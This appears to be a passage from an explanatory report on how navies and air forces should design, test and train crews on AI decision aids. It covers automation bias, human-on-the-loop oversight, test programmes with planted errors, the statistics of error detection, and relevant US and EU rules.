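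But a crew can't check the Top Secret original, so if the tool drops a qualification such as "unconfirmed" while converting a report, the pilot won't know. Conley said that people were "on the loop" rather than involved throughout, so they may not read every message before it goes out. That risk is probably worth taking for a missile warning, because a needless turn does much less harm than losing an aircraft. It would be much harder to justify if the message supported a strike.

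### A wider choice or a quicker approval?

Ohlund argues that speed gives commanders more options. A bomber can approach a target by several routes, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, jamming and intelligence. Software can work out many of these combinations, and the commander can keep several available as the situation develops. A staff that needs 19 minutes to produce its first plans may have no time to look for others.

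For example, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of assets such as the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. The trial made him consider that a space asset might do the job without endangering an aircraft and its crew.

Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool that suggests a satellite therefore gives him more options, but he is less able to judge that suggestion than one about an aircraft he knows. The tool could help by naming the specialist who should check the suggestion, or by showing what the satellite can see and when it will pass overhead.

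The opposing case is that people will do little more than approve what the software has already decided. Ohlund himself expects a move towards "human-on-the-loop" control. He told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, that the computer will then make all the recommendations and rank them for people, "who will then just make some final decisions". Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts the trials, said that a human will always make the final decision, but both statements can be true even if the operator accepts the top option every time.

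Which of these happens depends largely on what a headquarters does with the time it saves. Suppose a tool produces options in one minute for a task that used to take the staff 19 minutes. The staff could spend the other 18 minutes reviewing the options, or take on six tasks in the same 19 minutes, much as Sochia's team did.

| Options to review per task | Time per option, one task in 19 minutes | Time per option, six tasks in 19 minutes |
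|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 1 minute 48 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 300 | 3.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

With three options and one task, the staff can check fuel, weather and timing for each plan and still decide as quickly as before. They have only 13 seconds per option with ten options and six tasks, barely enough to read it. They could do six tasks and still review the options properly if most tasks were routine or if more people shared the work. In MASH, the Air Force's own example of success was the additional taskings that Sochia's team completed. A commander who wants the wider choice that Ohlund describes would have to set aside time for review and have the tool generate a few plans that differ in important ways, instead of as many as it can.

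## What human-factors research is needed, and how should an aid be tested?

The Air Force trials mostly scored the tools' plans rather than the operators' decisions, so a navy can't use them to estimate how often its watch officers would catch a bad recommendation. To find out, it first needs better answers to some general design questions, and then it needs to test its own aid with its own crews.

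### The National Academies' agenda

In 2022, the National Academies committee set out 57 research objectives for human-AI teams, some up to fifteen years away. Nine concern transparency and explanation.

The most basic question is which information an aid should show. The National Academies committee found that studies of transparency differed widely in what they displayed, so it couldn't say which information helped most. The answer may also depend on the task, the user and the time available. If the watch officer has three minutes, "Second radar lost" might be the most useful line on her screen, but it might distract her if she has only thirty seconds. The committee also asked how best to display each item. Designers generally favour simple graphics that combine several facts, but few had tested them on realistic military tasks. Experiments since then have compared several displays of an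 aid's reasoning, though mostly with students.

An aid that learns can also change after its operator has learned its faults. Suppose the officer has learned over six months that her aid often mislabels small patrol aircraft. An overnight update fixes that fault but makes the aid worse at recognising helicopters. She now wastes time checking correct labels for patrol aircraft and accepts wrong ones for helicopters. The committee notes that suppliers can update even conventional software remotely, with little notice to the operator. It wants research into quick ways to tell operators what has changed, perhaps by comparing it with what they already understood. For example, the aid could display "Helicopters: right 85% of the time, was 95%" at the start of her watch. Developers could supply these figures only if they retested the aid on every type of aircraft after each update.

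Other objectives concern how explanations are given. People may trust an explanation because they follow its reasoning, but also because it makes them feel good or sounds like an expert. An aid that talks like a pilot could therefore gain more trust than the accuracy of its labels justifies. The committee wants to know how much a voice or the word "I" adds to this effect. It also suggests letting people explain their decisions to the aid. If the officer rejects "hostile" because she has just spoken to the airport, the aid could use that fact in its next recommendation.

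### Live displays or briefings?

The committee records a dispute over when operators should get this information. Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness the committee uses, thinks they need it in real time. Even a well-trained officer's understanding of an aid will soon be out of date if the aid keeps changing. In the abstract of her webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley says that displays should show what is happening now and what is likely to happen next.

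Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher (not Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI), thinks operators will often be too busy to read such displays. Armed forces tend to automate a job because the people doing it are overloaded, so the officers who most need an aid have little attention left for its reasoning. He would move much of this information to training, planning and briefings beforehand, and to reviews afterwards.

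They disagree mainly about how much an officer can take in during a busy watch and how quickly her earlier knowledge of the aid goes out of date. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) gives each of them some support. Showing people the information behind an AI's planned routes increased their workload, as Miller would expect. But it also made them less likely to over-rely on the AI and improved the team's performance when the AI was unreliable.

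The dispute matters less for an agent that spends several minutes preparing a plan. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), users saw a diagram of an agent's steps after it had finished, and could check selected steps without having watched it work. A staff officer could do the same before approving a plan. The watch officer often has no time for this between the aid's work and her decision.

Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, propose an experiment directly relevant to the dispute. Participants would use a system that recommends responses to small hostile drones. Everyone would train once, then repeat a cycle of briefing, mission and review. Six groups would get information about how the system works at different stages.

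| Group | Training | Briefing | Mission | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |

If Endsley is right, group 3 should do clearly worse than group 5 because it has no live information. If Miller is right, it should do about as well, at least on busy missions. Barber and colleagues published this as a plan, and no results seem to have followed.

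No group gets only the live display, so the experiment can't show whether the display would be enough without good training. A new group could get only the live display, while group 3 still gets everything else. Endsley's argument also depends on the aid changing, and Miller's on the operator being busy, so the experiment should vary both.

| | The aid stays the same | An update has just changed the aid |
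|---|---|---|
| Quiet mission | Both groups should do well | The live display should win, because the training is out of date |
| Busy mission | Training and briefings should win, because nobody has time to read the display | Endsley and Miller make opposite predictions |

The bottom right-hand cell matters most to a navy, since a war is likely to bring both heavy workloads and hurried updates. The researchers would have to measure the first mission after the update, before group 3 could learn from a review what had changed.

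Removing live information can also remove facts that people need for the task. Barber and colleagues would therefore focus on information about the system's underlying logic, such as which rule of engagement led it to reject a response. In a version for the watch officer, every group would see an aircraft's height and speed, but only some would be told that the aid gives little weight to civilian codes.

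### The Navy's shorter list

*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where about two dozen scientists and sailors chose five priorities because the US Navy couldn't pursue 57 objectives at once.

| When | Priority |
|---|---|
| Near term | Measures of how well people and AI work together |
| Near term | Testbeds in which to study them |
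| Middle term | Ways for people and AI to share tasks |
| Far term | AI that keeps track of its human teammates |
| Far term | Development teams that combine several disciplines |

None of the five is specifically about transparency or explanation. Putting measures and testbeds first makes sense, because without them the Navy couldn't tell whether one display was better than another.

*Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (Wong, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments the Navy has since planned on two prototypes. Show & Tell lets people in a command centre move information between displays by speaking and gesturing. PADRE-UxS suggests alternative courses of action for uncrewed vehicles and explains them. The Navy is writing the code for both, so it can record what appears on the screen and every keystroke and mouse movement. These plans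 address the workshop's two near-term priorities, but the presentation gives no results.

### A test programme for one aid

Before sending the watch officer's aid to sea, a navy should compare how crews perform with it and with their present equipment. Each crew should handle the same kinds of scenario both ways. Half the crews should start with the aid and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either. The navy should also score the aid alone, to learn whether the officers improve on its recommendations or make them worse.

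The participants should eventually be experienced watch officers, but they are scarce. The 2025 Navy plan is to use college students in large experiments, civilian specialists who know the work in other experiments, and active-duty sailors to check the most promising results. This is a sensible way to reject confusing displays without taking up officers' time. However, researchers might also reject a display that confuses students but that an experienced officer could read at a glance, so a few sailors should try each design early.

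The scenarios need a realistic load, with forty aircraft, a busy radio and a captain who asks questions, because an easy scenario would make almost any aid look good. However, Wong and colleagues warn that realistic locations can make a scenario classified, and that a planning exercise run at its true pace could take weeks. They propose a public disaster-relief scenario, a more restricted one about defending a base, and classified ones from Navy schools.

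Testers also need to plant errors in the aid's output, because they can't measure how officers handle bad advice if the aid is always right during the test. The errors should resemble ones the aid really makes, such as calling an airliner with a broken radio hostile, because absurd errors would be too easy to catch. The tests should also include long periods in which the aid works well, since testing only a reliable or only an unreliable aid can give misleading results. In the 2023 study of planned routes, letting people interact more with the AI's suggestions worsened shared situation awareness and increased workload when the AI was completely reliable, but seemed to help awareness when it was unreliable.

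Rare events need separate scenarios, such as a new type of drone, a radar failure that leaves old positions on the screen, or a complete breakdown of the aid. Each scenario surprises a crew only the first time, so this part of the programme needs many crews rather than many hours with a few.

The whole team, including the captain, should take part in the test. On the Vincennes, the air warfare officer had access to the correct altitude, but the captain heard a false one. Testing one officer alone would miss that kind of failure, and would also miss a captain who treats the officer's hesitant "possibly hostile" as confirmation of the aid's label.

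Finally, the crews should use the aid for months. In the first week, they may be wary of it or curious about everything on the display. By the sixth month, they may have stopped opening the evidence or found ways around an annoying step. Testers should repeat the same measurements at intervals, switch off the aid for some sessions to check how well the crews perform without it, and test again after each significant update.

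### What each measure misses

Developers often judge an aid by its average accuracy. Holder, Huang and colleagues point out in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that this average may not reflect what matters to users, for whom some detections are much more important than others. A navy also needs several measures of the people using the aid, because each measure misses something.

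| Measure | What testers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Share of right recommendations that the officer accepts | She may accept everything without looking |
| Correct rejection | Share of wrong recommendations that she rejects | She may reject one and then make a different mistake |
| Time | Seconds from recommendation to decision | A fast decision may be an unchecked one |
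| Situation-awareness probes | Answers to questions such as "Which aircraft will be in range first?" | The questions may tell her what to watch, and pauses interrupt the task |
| Workload scales | Her ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort | She may feel comfortable because she has overlooked something |
| Recovery after failure | Time until the crew performs normally without the aid | It says little about wrong advice that nobody notices |

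Testers should report correct acceptance and correct rejection separately for each kind of recommendation. An officer who rejects 90 per cent of wrong recommendations to make a radio call but only 40 per cent of wrong recommendations to fire would still have a high average if radio recommendations were much more common. Recordings can also show whether she opened the radar record before deciding, and so whether she caught an error by checking or by luck.

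The National Academies committee describes a method by Gorman and colleagues for assessing recovery, which measures people and machines before, during and after a disturbance. Suppose a crew identifies 95 per cent of aircraft correctly, falls to 60 per cent when the aid stops and returns to 90 per cent after eight minutes. Testers should report the drop in accuracy as well as the recovery time, because the crew could shoot down an airliner during those eight minutes. The committee considers such methods promising but says they need more validation.

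None of these measures shows whether the crew achieved its mission. Wong and colleagues propose having subject experts define success for each scenario, since the best outcome depends on what the commander wants. A crew protecting a ferry route might have to accept more risk to its own ship than a crew fighting through a strait.

### How many errors must the officer catch?

Suppose testers plant 300 errors and the officers catch them all. This doesn't prove that they would never miss one. If officers miss a share m of errors, and each judgement is independent, the chance that they catch all n errors is

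(1 − m)ⁿ

With 95 per cent confidence, testers can rule out any miss rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The highest rate that they can't rule out is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If officers catch all 300 errors in a test, we can be about 95 per cent confident that their true miss rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Officers who missed one error in a hundred would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300.

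Testers who wait for natural errors need far more recommendations. If the aid is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, they would need 15,000 (300 / 0.02) to see 300 errors on average.

| Errors, all caught | Miss rate is probably below | Recommendations needed if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |

One officer handling 18 recommendations an hour would need 833 hours, or about 69 twelve-hour watches, to get through 15,000. Thirty officers sharing the work would need about 28 hours each. Results for rare events need caution, as the first row of the table shows. If thirty crews each meet a new drone once and all respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be more than 9 per cent.

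The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they rarely are. Some officers are more careful than others, so testers learn less from ten judgements by one person than from ten by different people. If thirty officers judge ten errors each, and the correlation between one officer's judgements is 0.1, the 300 errors provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The limit then rises from 1 per cent to nearly 2. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test. Catching 300 mislabelled airliners is little evidence of whether officers would notice an old radar position.

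Officers probably won't catch every error an aid makes, judging by the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, so a navy may learn more by comparing how many they catch with each of two displays. Testers need roughly 300 independent errors with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent in the share of errors that officers correctly reject.

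### Why planted errors make officers watchful

If a test mixes 300 errors with 300 correct recommendations to save time, the officer will soon notice that the aid is wrong half the time, and she will check everything.

She would be right to do so. On the earlier figures, a check that takes 50 seconds saves her 180 seconds on average when half the recommendations are wrong, but only 7.2 seconds when 2 per cent are wrong. She could therefore sensibly check every recommendation in the test and hardly any at sea. She will also be more alert in the test because each error she finds reminds her to look for another.

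This could make a dangerous aid look safe. An aid that makes 18 recommendations an hour, day and night, and is wrong 2 per cent of the time gives between eight and nine bad recommendations a day. If officers missed 1 per cent of them, as in the test, they would accept one about every twelve days. If they missed 30 per cent during ordinary watches, they would accept two or three every day.

Testers should therefore run two kinds of session. A short session with many errors shows whether officers can recognise the aid's mistakes when they are looking for them. Longer sessions with errors at the natural rate show whether officers keep checking for mistakes. If they catch most errors in the short session but few in the longer ones, they need a better prompt to check, or fewer recommendations. If they do badly in both, the display may not show them the evidence they need.

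Even in the longer sessions, officers know that somebody is watching. Testers can compare how often officers open the radar record in the simulator and on an ordinary watch. If officers open it four times as often in the simulator, the test probably overstates how many errors they would catch at sea. Testers should plant errors only in simulations, where nobody can act on a false label with a real weapon.

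### Training on the aid's failures

An officer can check more selectively if she knows when the aid tends to fail. Holder and colleagues say that suppliers often train users on polished demonstration data, which shows the system at its best. They recommend training users on real data from the place where they will use the system, and letting them experience its failures before they meet them at work.

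Wong and colleagues describe a small trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that did something similar. People studied selected images that an AI classifier had labelled correctly or incorrectly. They learned which visual features confused it and could then predict how it would perform. The watch officer could study fifty past tracks in the same way, including airliners that the aid had labelled hostile. Before she saw the aid's label for a new track, her instructor could ask whether she expected it to be right. Her answers would be a better test of whether she understood the aid's limits than a questionnaire about trust.

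Teams also need to practise what to do when the aid fails. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and McNeese, 2021) reports an experiment in which thirty teams of three operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team was a confederate who played an autonomous agent, and the researchers introduced failures during the missions. Teams that had trained in coordination photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. A person playing a machine may not fail the way software does, but the result supports training crews together instead of teaching each officer alone at a console.

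Showing people an aid's failures could put them off using it altogether. Wong and colleagues report that sailors and other personnel who received a poorly tested AI prototype distrusted it at once and used it little, even after two weeks of use and several software patches. Trainers can reduce this risk by showing failures together with the conditions that cause them, and by including cases where the aid is right and a person would probably be wrong. Training can't, and shouldn't, remove users' distrust of an aid that really is unreliable.

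The National Academies committee recommends practice scenarios that include disturbances, unusual cases and entirely new events. Repeating this training whenever the aid changes takes time, and the Army's eight-hour Maven course has little room for such scenarios.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them clear feedback on the system's status. The directive also requires realistic testing, and training that covers the system's limits.

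The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which include systems that point out or prioritise targets for an operator to select. An aid built into a warship's combat system could therefore come under it, but a separate planning tool might not. The directive sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations operators must catch, so a navy could comply without measuring how many they catch.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to the research on reliance. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. But the experiments on explanations and confidence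 show that people can be given relevant information and still accept bad advice, so an on-screen warning would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

The Act doesn't apply to AI that armed forces or others use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European navy's combat aid would therefore fall outside Article 14. The exclusion wouldn't cover a coastguard using the same software for civilian work, and Article 14 would apply if that use were high-risk under the Act.

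A navy can still put a stricter standard in its own contract. For example, it could require that experienced crews reject at least 90 per cent of wrong recommendations to fire, in test sessions where the aid makes errors at its natural rate, and that the supplier repeat the test after every major update.
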